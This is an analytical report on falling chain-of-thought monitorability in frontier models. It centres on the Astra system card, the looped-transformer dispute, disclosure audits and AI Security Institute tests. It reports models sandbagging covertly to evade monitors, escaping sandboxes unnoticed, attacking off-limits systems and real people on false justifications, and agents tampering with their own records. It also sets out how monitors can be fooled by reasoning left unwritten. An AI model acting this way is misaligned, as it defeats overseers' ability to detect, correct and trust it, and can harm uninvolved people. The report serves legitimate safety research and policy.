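Explicit instructions to avoid detection made a much larger difference. Sandbagging, or failing a test on purpose, matters because companies use tests to decide whether a model is dangerous. When told to sandbag on a quiz about dangerous knowledge, both Astra and Sol did so, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to evade detection, a monitor that checked their reasoning specifically for sandbagging caught nearly 100% of Sol's deliberate failures but fewer than 11% of Astra's.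 On programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's.

Reading the actions as well doesn't help much here, because a deliberate wrong answer looks the same as an honest one. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none of either model's deliberate failures on the quiz. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This finding has the widest consequences of any in the system card, because many of the other results depend on the model having tried.

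Astra failed at one kind of concealment. OpenAI asked it to do a programming job while secretly solving hard mathematics problems, each of which Astra needs at least 1,000 tokens of output to solve. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that saw everything always noticed. OpenAI infers that Astra cannot yet hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and that the danger may largely be limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning.

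*Astra is hard to monitor* objects that this inference is too generous. A model could write out the innocent parts of a task, get most of the benefit of reasoning at length, and leave the incriminating decision unwritten. The objection is a good one, because a monitor looking for irrelevant mathematics in OpenAI's test could find evidence at every step of the secret task, which it couldn't do if only one step in the plan were bad.

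Astra can also do more reasoning than Sol without writing it down. The AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra solves half of competition mathematics problems that take humans 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

### The results in Astra's favour

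OpenAI released Astra despite these results because it considers the model less likely than Sol to do anything a monitor would need to catch. The company's behavioural tests support that view.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys instructions about its reasoning (750–1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics solved without written reasoning, half the time | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
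| Deliberate quiz failures caught from the reasoning, when told to evade | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |
| Tries to get past an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Tries to get past other barriers, such as access errors | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks an off-limits system during very hard cyber tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated workplace tasks | 73 | 34 |

The last row may overstate the improvement, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour in those tasks by judging the models' chains of thought. A model that writes less about its misbehaviour will get fewer flags even if it misbehaves just as often. This could explain the whole difference only if the monitor caught serious misbehaviour by Astra less than half as often as it caught Sol's, since 34 is 47% of 73. A drop that large is possible on some of the tests above but seems unlikely across ordinary office work, though a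 smaller drop could still account for part of the improvement.

The tests of refusals and barriers are stronger evidence, because a grader can see from the model's actions whether it tried to get past them. But Astra may have known it was being tested. In the simulated workplace tasks, its reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI removed the cases in which either model showed awareness and found that Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. However, this correction only catches suspicions that the model writes down, and a model that writes less will write them down less often.

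Astra also attacked targets outside its assignment in simulated cyber tests run by the AI Security Institute, an outside tester. It did so in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often discussed the limits of its assignment in its reasoning before exceeding them, so the testers could still learn something useful from its reasoning.

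OpenAI's case for release therefore rests on Astra's good behaviour, and part of the evidence for that behaviour comes from reading the model's reasoning, which has become less informative. The company considered monitorability when deciding whether to deploy Astra, as the 2025 joint paper had recommended, and concluded that better alignment outweighed the loss. It also extended its monitoring to every external use of Astra that involves tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

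### Recurrent depth and opaque serial depth

Two days before the release, public attention was mostly on a report that OpenAI had changed the model's design, a subject the system card hardly mentions. The technique, recurrent depth, changes how much a model can compute before it has to write anything.

A conventional transformer has to generate text to continue a line of reasoning beyond one pass through its layers. In a looped transformer, a block of layers feeds its output back into its own input several times without producing readable text between passes. Because the block uses the same weights each time, a developer gets some of the benefit of many more layers without having to store them. The Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing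 power.

Looping can increase a model's opaque serial depth, the longest run of steps it can take without writing anything. In an invented example where each pass through a layer counts as one step, a plain model with 100 layers has an opaque serial depth of 100. A looped model that also has 100 layers but runs 20 of them five times has a depth of 80 + (5 × 20), or 180.

If a problem needs 900 steps, each depending on the one before, the plain model needs at least nine passes through its layers, so it has to write at least eight tokens before it can begin its answer. The looped model needs five passes and can manage with four tokens, which leaves a monitor less text to read. If the developer instead ran the block 50 times, the depth would be 80 + (50 × 20), or 1,080, and the model could begin its answer without first writing anything for a monitor to read. Real models write far more than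 the minimum and real problems may need far more steps, but the proportions matter more than the exact counts.

The same calculation explains why people disagreed so sharply about the news. On this measure, a looped model with a depth of 180 is no more opaque than a plain model with 180 layers, which nobody would have called a scandal. But a developer could go from five loops to fifty without a new invention, although it would have to train the model to use the extra loops.

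### What is known about Astra's design

The technology publication The Information broke the story, citing a person with knowledge of Astra's development. It reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth to improve the model, and that Astra and models like it would reveal less of their thinking as a result. It added that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem with Astra itself. People inside OpenAI and elsewhere worried about developers who might take the technique further.

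Fortune's account is broadly similar but easier to misread. Kahn writes that a looped transformer's only natural-language output is its final answer, which would be true of a model that did all its reasoning in loops. But Astra also writes a chain of thought, and most of OpenAI's monitorability results come from reading it.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded on 2 September that he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. According to Kahn, Pachocki and several colleagues also said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. Another OpenAI researcher, Micah Carroll, denied that the company was using "neuralese" in place of text.

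The factor of two is the only number OpenAI gave. The company has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't use the ratio to work out Astra's. The ratio also doesn't show how much of Astra's depth comes from loops, which part of the model they run through, or how much they improve performance. In the system card, OpenAI refers only to "any architectural changes", without naming one. Pachocki promised to share more later. A week after the story broke, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still called the claims about Astra's architecture rumours.

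People also circulated the stronger allegation that OpenAI had deliberately limited what others could see of the model's thinking to make it more capable. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't confirmed this either.

### Whether OpenAI crossed a red line

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs a non-profit working on AI standards, wrote that if the first report was true, OpenAI seemed to have crossed one of the industry's "few redlines". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that OpenAI's use of the technique was "potentially reckless". He noted that reading the models' reasoning had been one of the only ways to work out how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July.

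Nobody had written down the red line Adler had in mind. The 2025 joint paper and OpenAI's safety framework contain no rule against such designs. The Frontier Model Forum prefers designs that need text for long reasoning, and a model with at most twice GPT-4's depth, which is Pachocki's figure for Astra, still needs it. If that figure is right, OpenAI went against none of the three.

OpenAI seems to have broken an informal taboo, which many researchers understood as a rule against any recurrence in a frontier model. Such a taboo is simple because anyone who knows a model's design can tell whether it has loops, whereas no one has agreed how many loops are too many. Once a leading company adopts a few, the debate becomes about how many to allow. Rob Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, predicted that OpenAI would start with a little recurrence and steadily increase it, because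 there was no clear place to stop.

Pachocki's reply did more to weaken the accusation than to ease this fear of precedent. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, had first called the news very bad if true. After the reply, he called the change only a minor increase in opaque serial depth, but insisted that companies go no further until they have much better tools for alignment and for reading models' internal states. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, wasn't very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but saw a serious risk of a slide towards many loops. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project and once worked at OpenAI, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low and told him that "others might" go further even if OpenAI didn't.

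Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said his group had relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Those agents had been very interested in tampering with their own records, and Greenblatt thought that agents able to plan at length without text could have built a false account of events that investigators would struggle to detect. His colleague Alex Mallen added that once companies depended on models that reason without text, they would have to give up a lot to go back.

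Some people at OpenAI thought that critics were defending the wrong thing. Joshua Achiam argued that readable reasoning was always going to be too fragile for long-term safety, so coordinating everyone around it was a poor strategy. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a method's eventual failure is no reason to break it while it is still useful and has no replacement. Shavit's argument is stronger. Achiam may well be right about the long run, but the investigation into Hugging Face that same summer depended on text.

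The joint paper also asked developers to record decisions about unmonitorable architectures in their system cards. Astra still has a monitorable chain of thought, though a worse one, so the request may not strictly apply. But Pachocki co-wrote the paper, as TNW noted. A paragraph in the system card giving Astra's depth and explaining the limit would have answered most of the questions that critics had to ask on social media. Protecting trade secrets is a reasonable motive for leaving this out, but outsiders are left with only OpenAI's word that it observed a limit.

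### Why monitorability fell

Pachocki maintained that monitoring would get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Four days later, in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gave several reasons why OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at thinking about and manipulating their own reasoning. And they are becoming much more capable without any written reasoning, as the training that precedes reinforcement learning improves.

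OpenAI's evidence about architecture is narrower than this suggests. In the system card, the company says it is "quite confident" that the changes in controllability are not "differentially" due to architectural changes. That statement doesn't cover the growth in what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning, which is the ability that extra depth would be expected to increase. OpenAI also reports that controllability rises with that ability. If loops increased the ability, and the ability made the reasoning easier to control, then the architecture contributed indirectly. The most convincing test would compare two trained models that differ only in their loops, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test.

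The numbers give Pachocki some support, though. He says depth has at most doubled since GPT-4, several generations ago, while the AI Security Institute's estimate of the mathematics models can do without writing rose more than eightfold between Sol and Astra alone. A small increase in depth could let a model solve many more problems, but it would be surprising if modest looping explained most of such a jump.

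*Astra is hard to monitor* attributes much of the decline to better capabilities, but argues that something else must have contributed. Based on Astra's general abilities, the paper estimates that it should manage problems of about five to nine minutes without writing out its reasoning, but it managed problems of 31 minutes. That estimate is one person's guess, and possible leaks of the test problems weaken it further. The stronger evidence is that controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI had reported in March that it falls. The March result came from a single small open-weight model, so it may never have applied to frontier models. But Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher who worked on both the March study and the joint paper, said that controllability had not risen during reinforcement learning in the company's earlier models either. Something about Astra's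 training was different, and OpenAI said it was still looking for the cause.

One possible cause is accidental pressure on the model's reasoning. OpenAI says it is "fairly confident" that there were no significant direct pressures of this kind, which is a cautious claim given that it already had a system for detecting them. Another possible cause is the training text, which now includes much public discussion of how AI companies read their models' reasoning.

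Pachocki's first cause also deserves more attention than it got. If supervising a model's messages changes the reasoning mixed in with them, then some of the pressure on that reasoning comes from how OpenAI trains its models, even though no grader scores the reasoning itself. Korbak and colleagues had warned about this effect in 2025. As Pachocki says, it is unrelated to architecture, but it isn't an unavoidable result of intelligence either, and a company could try to separate reasoning from communication more cleanly. Pachocki hopes that a better understanding of how training objectives interact will make models easier to monitor again.

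The right policy depends on how much of the decline comes from causes a company can fix by removing loops or changing its graders. If the decline comes from capability alone, as OpenAI mostly believes, then every developer that builds a more capable model will face it, and a rule about loops would only slow the decline. Adler's red line would still be worth having, since extra depth would add to the problem, but it couldn't preserve monitorability by itself. When OpenAI introduced its monitorability tests in 2025, it acknowledged that researchers worried monitorability might not survive changes in training procedure and data, or even continued scaling.

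### Pachocki's pledge

At Astra's launch event, Pachocki made what sounds like the strongest promise any company has made about monitorability. TechRadar quotes him as saying that OpenAI would not accept a decline in its ability to monitor alignment "beyond a certain level" and that "we will withhold scaling until we can regain enough confidence." Unlike the companies' promises about training methods, this one is about results, and it includes a consequence that would hurt the company.

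OpenAI didn't publish the level. A published level would have to specify at least which test counts, what the monitor is allowed to read and what score is too low. The monitoring score for catching hidden sandbagging from the reasoning fell from nearly perfect with Sol to below 11% with Astra. The score for catching attacks on the decoy system, where the monitor had full access to the actions, stayed at 100%. A company that could choose between these measures after seeing the results could report either a steep decline or none.

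OpenAI released Astra, so either the model's results are still above the level or the tests on which it did worst don't count towards the level. A sceptic could fairly conclude that the level is low. A more sympathetic reading is that OpenAI judges its monitoring as a whole, including its monitoring of actions, and that it could accept some loss of monitorability because Astra behaved better.

The written versions are also softer than the spoken one. In the system card, OpenAI says it will not accept further degradation beyond a limit "without new ways to demonstrate alignment generalization", meaning ways to show that a model will behave well in situations unlike its training. Such a method would allow the company to go past the limit. OpenAI adds that monitorability could come from reading activations or training models to confess, instead of from chains of thought. This is sensible if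 those methods work, but it means the pledge doesn't specifically protect readable reasoning. In his essay, Pachocki says only that OpenAI will withhold further scaling "as needed".

No version of the pledge names anyone to decide when the company has reached the limit. The decision therefore falls by default to OpenAI's leaders, who would weigh an expensive training run against a test result they could interpret in several ways. Pachocki seems aware of this weakness, since the same essay calls for commitments like the Preparedness Framework to become mandatory standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. OpenAI could have invited an auditor to judge its pledge without waiting for a law. The company said it would share more about its approach in the coming months, and Korbak said the same about how much monitorability he and his colleagues believe is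 required.

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models later in September. The company said the pause was for safety and security work, which is too broad a reason to show that it was acting on the pledge or that monitorability had fallen below any particular level. A pause to repair the barriers around a model would have been just as necessary if its reasoning had been perfectly readable.

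The limit on looping is a better candidate for a real sacrifice. If OpenAI could have built a cheaper or more capable model with more loops, but used fewer to keep the reasoning legible, then it accepted a monitorability tax on Astra, and the norm constrained it in the way that matters most. OpenAI's researchers say they limited looping for this reason. But a sceptic of the panic, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, thought it unlikely that Astra used very deep loops because such models are difficult to train. If so, OpenAI may have given up little by setting the limit. Only the company's records of the designs it tried and rejected could show whether it did.

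On 9 September, US senator Richard Blumenthal asked for some of this information in a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Blumenthal (2026) wrote that the company appeared to be putting performance and profit ahead of public safety. He asked what steps OpenAI had taken to assess how "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" would affect oversight of its agents. He also asked why it had deployed a model it knew was better at evading monitoring, only weeks after its agents had hacked other companies. OpenAI's answer to the second question, given in the system card, is that Astra is better behaved. The card contains almost nothing on the first. Blumenthal set a deadline of 24 September, but his letter was a request, so OpenAI was free to decide how much to disclose.

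## What companies report and what independent testers find

OpenAI's account of Astra covers one model, and OpenAI ran most of the tests itself. To find out whether other companies' models are also becoming harder to monitor, outsiders need comparable reports from each company or tests of their own. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, examines what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October. It updates a July version that predated Astra.

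### Five conditions for monitoring a chain of thought

Davies and Bearman describe CoT monitoring as a chain of five conditions, each dependent on the ones before it. For each condition, they propose an indicator that a company could disclose.

The first condition is that the model produces a chain of thought and needs it for complex reasoning. The indicator is whether the company lets qualified outsiders read the raw reasoning and gives them the relevant details of the model's architecture. Outsiders need both because a looped model could keep writing text while doing more of its reasoning outside that text. Access to the raw reasoning also lets them check the company's figures for the other four conditions.

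The reasoning must also be in readable human language, a property Davies and Bearman call naturalness. They suggest having an AI grader, calibrated against human ratings, score the reasoning from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). In an October report on agents that had suppressed monitoring alerts, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' reasoning, presumably because readers couldn't follow the original.

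Readable reasoning is of little use if it doesn't reflect what the model computed. Davies and Bearman list three ways this can happen, and a test for each:

- **Rationalisation.** The model settles on an answer, then writes plausible reasons for it. Testers plant a cue that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.
- **Scaffolding.** The model needs to write something in order to compute the answer, but the words don't describe the computation. Testers alter the reasoning and see whether performance falls as it should.
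- **Steganography.** The model hides information in its choice or order of words. Testers paraphrase the reasoning and see whether performance drops.

No single test catches all three, so the faithfulness indicator is a set of tests. A company would report results from before and after the later stages of training, so readers could see whether that training made the reasoning less faithful.

The last two conditions, detection and uplift, concern the monitor. Detection is measured by the share of harmful behaviours the monitor misses. Uplift is how much better the monitor does when it can read the reasoning as well as the actions.

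Suppose a monitor catches 60 of 100 harmful attempts from the actions alone, and 90 when it also reads the reasoning. The uplift is 30 percentage points. It would fall to 10 if the next model's figures were 60 and 70, because the reasoning is less informative, but also if they were 85 and 95, even though oversight has improved. A reader therefore needs both detection rates to interpret the uplift.

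### How Davies and Bearman chose the indicators

Davies and Bearman chose the five indicators from 21 candidates. They scored each candidate from 1 to 5 on five questions: how informative it is, whether a validated method exists, whether outsiders can verify the result, how easily a company could collect it, and how realistic it is to expect companies to adopt it. They then generally took the highest-scoring candidate for each condition, rather than the top five overall. Access to the reasoning scored highest, at 22 out of 25. Details of the architecture scored only 17, mainly because companies regard them as sensitive, but they were included because access to the reasoning text can't show whether the model needs that text.

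Naturalness tied at 18 with a measure of how much the model writes and how fully its reasoning covers the causes of its answer. Davies and Bearman chose naturalness as the more direct measure of readability. That choice looks less obvious in light of Astra, because most of its loss of monitorability came from writing less, and a readability score doesn't measure reasoning that a model left out. The detection and uplift figures should still reflect some of the loss.

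The scoring also excludes optimisation pressure on the chain of thought, the subject of most companies' training promises. This indicator got full marks for informativeness because such pressure is the best-documented cause of concealed reasoning, but it got the lowest mark for verifiability and a total of only 12. Davies and Bearman prefer indicators of how monitorable a model is to indicators of what made it so, partly because companies are much less likely to disclose details of training. This is sensible for a scorecard that depends on public information, but it means a company could train on its models' reasoning and still earn full marks if it published all the results.

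The scores are rough, and Davies and Bearman call the rankings indicative. One author of the July version assigned the scores and the other reviewed them, and about ten outside researchers commented on the leading candidates. The authors defined only the scores 1 and 5, so the scores in between are a matter of judgment. A one-point change would break either of the two ties.

### The result for each company

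| Condition | Indicator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning exists and is necessary | Access and architecture | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Reasoning is readable | Naturalness | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Reasoning reflects the computation | Faithfulness | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Monitor catches harmful behaviour | Detection | Partial | Partial | Partial |
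| Reasoning helps the monitor | Uplift | Full | Full | Full |

No company reports all five indicators. Davies and Bearman add that each indicator has been reported by at least one company, and conclude that reporting all five is feasible. But on four of the five, no company earned more than a partial mark. Companies typically got partial marks for covering only one domain or method, publishing the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or giving a summary instead of raw data. The audit shows that companies will disclose something about each condition, but not that any of them would publish a complete set of faithfulness tests.

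Companies with identical marks also differ in what they report. Google DeepMind reports readability in the form that Davies and Bearman propose, but doesn't systematically report faithfulness in its safety reports. Anthropic and OpenAI do report faithfulness, each using its own tests. OpenAI was the first to include uplift in an ordinary release, in March 2026 with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic compares monitors with and without access to the reasoning on SHADE-Arena, the test in which a model secretly carries out a second task. Google DeepMind reports results for actions alone, reasoning alone and both together. Because the tasks and scoring differ, readers can't tell whose models are easiest to monitor, even though all three companies get full marks for uplift.

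Davies and Bearman worked only from public documents, so they could not check whether any of the published figures were right. They recommend that embedded evaluators or an independent verification body repeat the audit with deeper access.

The five indicators also don't cover whether a monitor runs on all the activity that matters. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running at the time. A company could have excellent results on every indicator and still miss an attack because its monitor wasn't running.

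### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind report about their own models

Google DeepMind published a safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model in October. As Davies and Bearman quote it, the company found monitorability "more challenging compared to past models", but said the reasoning was still "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". After adjusting for reasoning length, the company also found that Argon was no better at controlling its chain of thought than the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro.

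That last finding is good news about Argon's abilities, but it is weaker evidence of how easy Argon is to oversee. It adjusts for length, whereas a monitor has to work with whatever the model writes. OpenAI had found that models control short chains of thought more easily than long ones. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's test suite, reports in its abstract that longer chains are typically easier to monitor. If Argon usually writes less than its predecessor, it could be harder to monitor in practice even though the two are equally controllable at any given length.

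Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models, the Mythos class. In September it reported that, with the prompt that worked best, Claude Mythos 5.1 showed "slightly increased" controllability compared with Mythos Preview. OpenAI's score for Astra, by contrast, was nearly four times its predecessor's. Anthropic's automated audits also keep finding reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, but they find less of it in the company's more powerful models, so monitorability appears to have improved on that measure.

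A rise in controllability can matter even if nobody has taught the model to hide anything. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026), researchers trained models on mathematical reasoning rewritten in a particular style, a plausibly harmless way to give a model a persona. The models became harder to monitor even though the training included no practice at concealment or evading a monitor, but prompting them to be transparent helped. The paper also cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that models can acquire controllability by imitating the reasoning of a more controllable model, so the property could spread from older models to newer ones without any new pressure on the reasoning. Because the researchers built their models to study the problem, the experiment can't show how much of this has happened in Mythos 5.1 or any other commercial model.

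### The AI Security Institute's tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from several companies before release. In May 2026 it published *Loss of Oversight*, which draws on a literature review and 25 interviews with experts from companies, government, universities and non-profit groups. AISI summarised it in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* AISI examined five sources of evidence about a model: its behaviour, its chain of thought, its internal activations and circuits, the design of its memory, and training that makes it more honest. For each source, AISI asked which properties overseers rely on, how they might degrade and what could preserve them. A readable chain of thought is only one of the five, so losing some of that readability would matter less if the other sources stayed reliable.

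The institute has tracked these properties in its pre-release tests since then. On 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) gave the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

Without writing out any steps, Astra solved mathematics problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. By the same measure, the limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

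In another test, testers told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. AISI says this finding applies only when models are explicitly told what to omit, and it gives no figure for how often they omit content in ordinary use.

The institute also asked models to break out of a sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest of the simulated sandboxes, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI calls DERWENT without naming its developer, escaped undetected in 32%. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

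The 45% figure counts only the runs in which the model went through with the attempt. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, and the model refused in 64% of runs. Out of 1,000 runs, it would have tried to escape in 360 and succeeded unnoticed in 162, or about 16%. An earlier model that never refused and succeeded 15% of the time would have escaped almost as often. The result is evidence that Mythos 5.2 is better at evading this kind of monitor when it tries, but not that it escapes more often overall. Because the model refused so often, the attempts it did make may also not be typical.

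Even so, this may be the most worrying of the three results. Since Astra's release, the main reassurance about thinner reasoning has been that a monitor can still read a model's actions, as it did in OpenAI's decoy test. AISI's test suggests that models are also getting better at evading monitors that rely on actions alone, at least where the sandbox is weak and the escape is simple.

### Models that know someone is watching

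Such tests may also understate the problem if a model behaves differently under observation. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. That remark supports Google DeepMind's description of the reasoning as informative, because a less candid model might have left it out. But it also gives reason to doubt that Argon's reasoning would look the same if the model thought nobody would read it.

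A model's reasoning can be readable and still mislead the reader. During one of AISI's cyber evaluations in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the evaluation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the pattern was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

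A monitor reading Mythos 5's reasoning would have seen both the plan and an excuse for it, and might have accepted the excuse. A high readability score wouldn't rule this out. Davies and Bearman recognise this risk and want at least one of a company's uplift tests to include biased reasoning, to show whether it misleads the monitor.

### Where the results agree

AISI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report that recent models are harder to monitor than earlier ones, but none says monitoring has become useless. AISI still considers it valuable where misbehaviour is hard to disguise or takes long reasoning to carry out, though it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about Astra. OpenAI also reported that its agents tried to tamper with their own records and weaken monitoring of internal work. According to 凤凰网, the agents' reasoning stayed transparent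 in these cases, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully altered it.

The agreement on direction is fairly convincing because AISI doesn't sell models and ran its own tests. But the confirmation is not wholly independent, because AISI tests models that companies give it, and the silent mathematics results in OpenAI's system card came from AISI.

The size of the decline is much harder to compare. AISI and OpenAI both measured how well Astra follows instructions about its reasoning, and AISI's score was much higher. OpenAI's figure covers one range of reasoning lengths, Google DeepMind adjusted for length in another way, and Anthropic used the prompt that worked best. Each company also compared its new model with a different predecessor. A small rise at Anthropic and a large one at OpenAI may reflect a real difference between the models, but nobody has published results from the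 same test on both.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also defines monitorability more broadly, as how well an overseer can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and any other evidence. The sandbox result falls under that definition but isn't direct evidence about chains of thought, so it neither confirms nor contradicts what Anthropic says about the reasoning of its Mythos models.

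Davies and Bearman chose to specify what a company should report but not which test it should use, which makes companies harder to compare. They did so partly because companies might train their models to do well on a fixed test. They hope that several indicators together will expose a company that games one of them. But a company that picks its own tests can pick ones that make its models look good. An outside tester can avoid both problems by running the same private tests on every company's models. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) is one possible basis for such tests. It combines longer main tasks, such as an eight-hour programming exercise, with nine side tasks, such as installing a package that has a severe security flaw.

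### Redwood's proposal on architecture

None of these tests would have shown how much OpenAI had changed Astra's design, the question that caused most of the alarm about it. A week after the release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked companies to publish three things.

The first is a regular report on how much reasoning a company's models could do without text. Redwood suggests using opaque serial depth, the measure that came up in the dispute over Astra, and having outsiders verify the figures. The report would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes the company uses only for research. Redwood wants to include prototypes because a company can abandon a design more easily early in its research.

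Companies could report a model's depth without publishing its design. Redwood suggests stating the depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, calculated in the same way. If the open model had a depth of 100 and the company reported a multiple of 3, anyone could work out that the company's model had a depth of about 300. Pachocki made this kind of comparison between Astra and GPT-4, but without a published baseline. The verifier might not need to see the design either. Redwood thinks it could be enough to interview employees and give them a way to tell the verifier if the company's account was false.

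Depth is an incomplete measure because it would hardly change if agents communicated by passing each other parts of their internal states instead of text. Redwood therefore also wants companies to say how their agents communicate. It also proposes checking whether a new design improves what a model can do without written reasoning by more than the model's general improvement would predict.

The second request is for evidence about monitorability itself, which outside experts would review about every six months and supplement with their own experiments. In the stress tests Redwood sketches, a model tries to complete a harmful side task without being caught. Testers first tell it to evade the monitor, then search for a more effective prompt, and then train it to evade. Some training is necessary because a model that was deliberately failing to evade might otherwise seem easier to catch than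 it is. Reviewers would also look at real misbehaviour from ordinary use and check which steps of its plan the model had left out of its reasoning.

Finally, companies would publish a policy on designs that could reduce monitorability, explaining how they identify such designs, what evidence would show that one is safe to use, and how they weigh performance against monitorability. Redwood would also like to know roughly what share of research computing power and staff goes into these designs. Companies would have to reveal some trade secrets, but Redwood thinks the public interest justifies this.

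No company appears to have adopted the proposal. Davies and Bearman, whose audit runs to mid-October, mention it only as a proposal and give all three companies a partial mark for access and architecture. The audit is weak evidence about what companies have done since, but a verified report on depth would have been hard to miss. The proposal deserves more support than it has had, because it would let people debate a number instead of rumours, and the verification it asks for takes fairly little work.

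### What disclosure has changed

Davies and Bearman want companies to disclose more partly because they expect disclosure to affect behaviour. A company would be embarrassed to let monitorability fall, and might be more willing to pay to preserve it if it could see competitors doing the same. But Davies and Bearman also argue that companies could easily accept their scheme because it "would not constrain what developers do, only what they report".

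Astra is the best test of the first idea so far. OpenAI's figures drew criticism from researchers, the press and at least two US senators, none of whom could have measured the decline themselves. OpenAI had written down the figures before it released the model, and it released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that pressure on a company's reputation may not be enough, which seems right. The criticism also came after the release, too late to influence the decision to release the model.

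Disclosing the most may have hurt OpenAI. It published detailed results, including several that made Astra look bad, and drew far more scrutiny than Google DeepMind did for saying that Argon was "more challenging" to monitor. If companies notice this, they may describe their results in vague terms instead of publishing numbers. Requiring every company to report the same metrics would remove the advantage of being vague.

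Independent testing puts little pressure on a company that the tester doesn't name. AISI reported that DERWENT escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts, but customers, journalists and legislators can't question the developer without knowing who it is. AISI may have had to promise anonymity to test the model.

AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister about the wider problem on 30 November. Inc. Russia reports that the institute planned to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks, covering the monitoring of frontier models among other things. According to the same report, developers decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable in their products, and outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to their own limits. Standards could give companies common tests, but unless they also set a minimum score for release, OpenAI could have met them and still released Astra.

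## What outsiders are allowed to see

Outsiders need to read a model's reasoning to check a company's monitorability figures, and the company decides who may read it. Ordinary customers see the least, while a few testing groups see much more under contracts that also control what they may say about it.

### What customers get

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a summary written by a model. Anthropic displayed the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but began summarising longer reasoning with Claude 4 that May. Google replaced Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries the same month. OpenAI's customers still got only summaries in September 2026, according to *Beyond Training*. DeepSeek, the main exception, shows users the full reasoning and publishes its models' weights. Academic researchers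 usually see what customers see, unless a company makes a special arrangement with them.

Davies and Bearman think two of the companies' grounds for withholding a model's reasoning are legitimate. The first is that a rival could put many thousands of questions to the model, collect the reasoning and train its own model to imitate it. The reasoning is more useful to the rival than the answers alone because it shows each step. The second is that a model sometimes writes dangerous information in its reasoning and leaves it out of its answer. It might write out how to make a poison while concluding that it should refuse to explain it.

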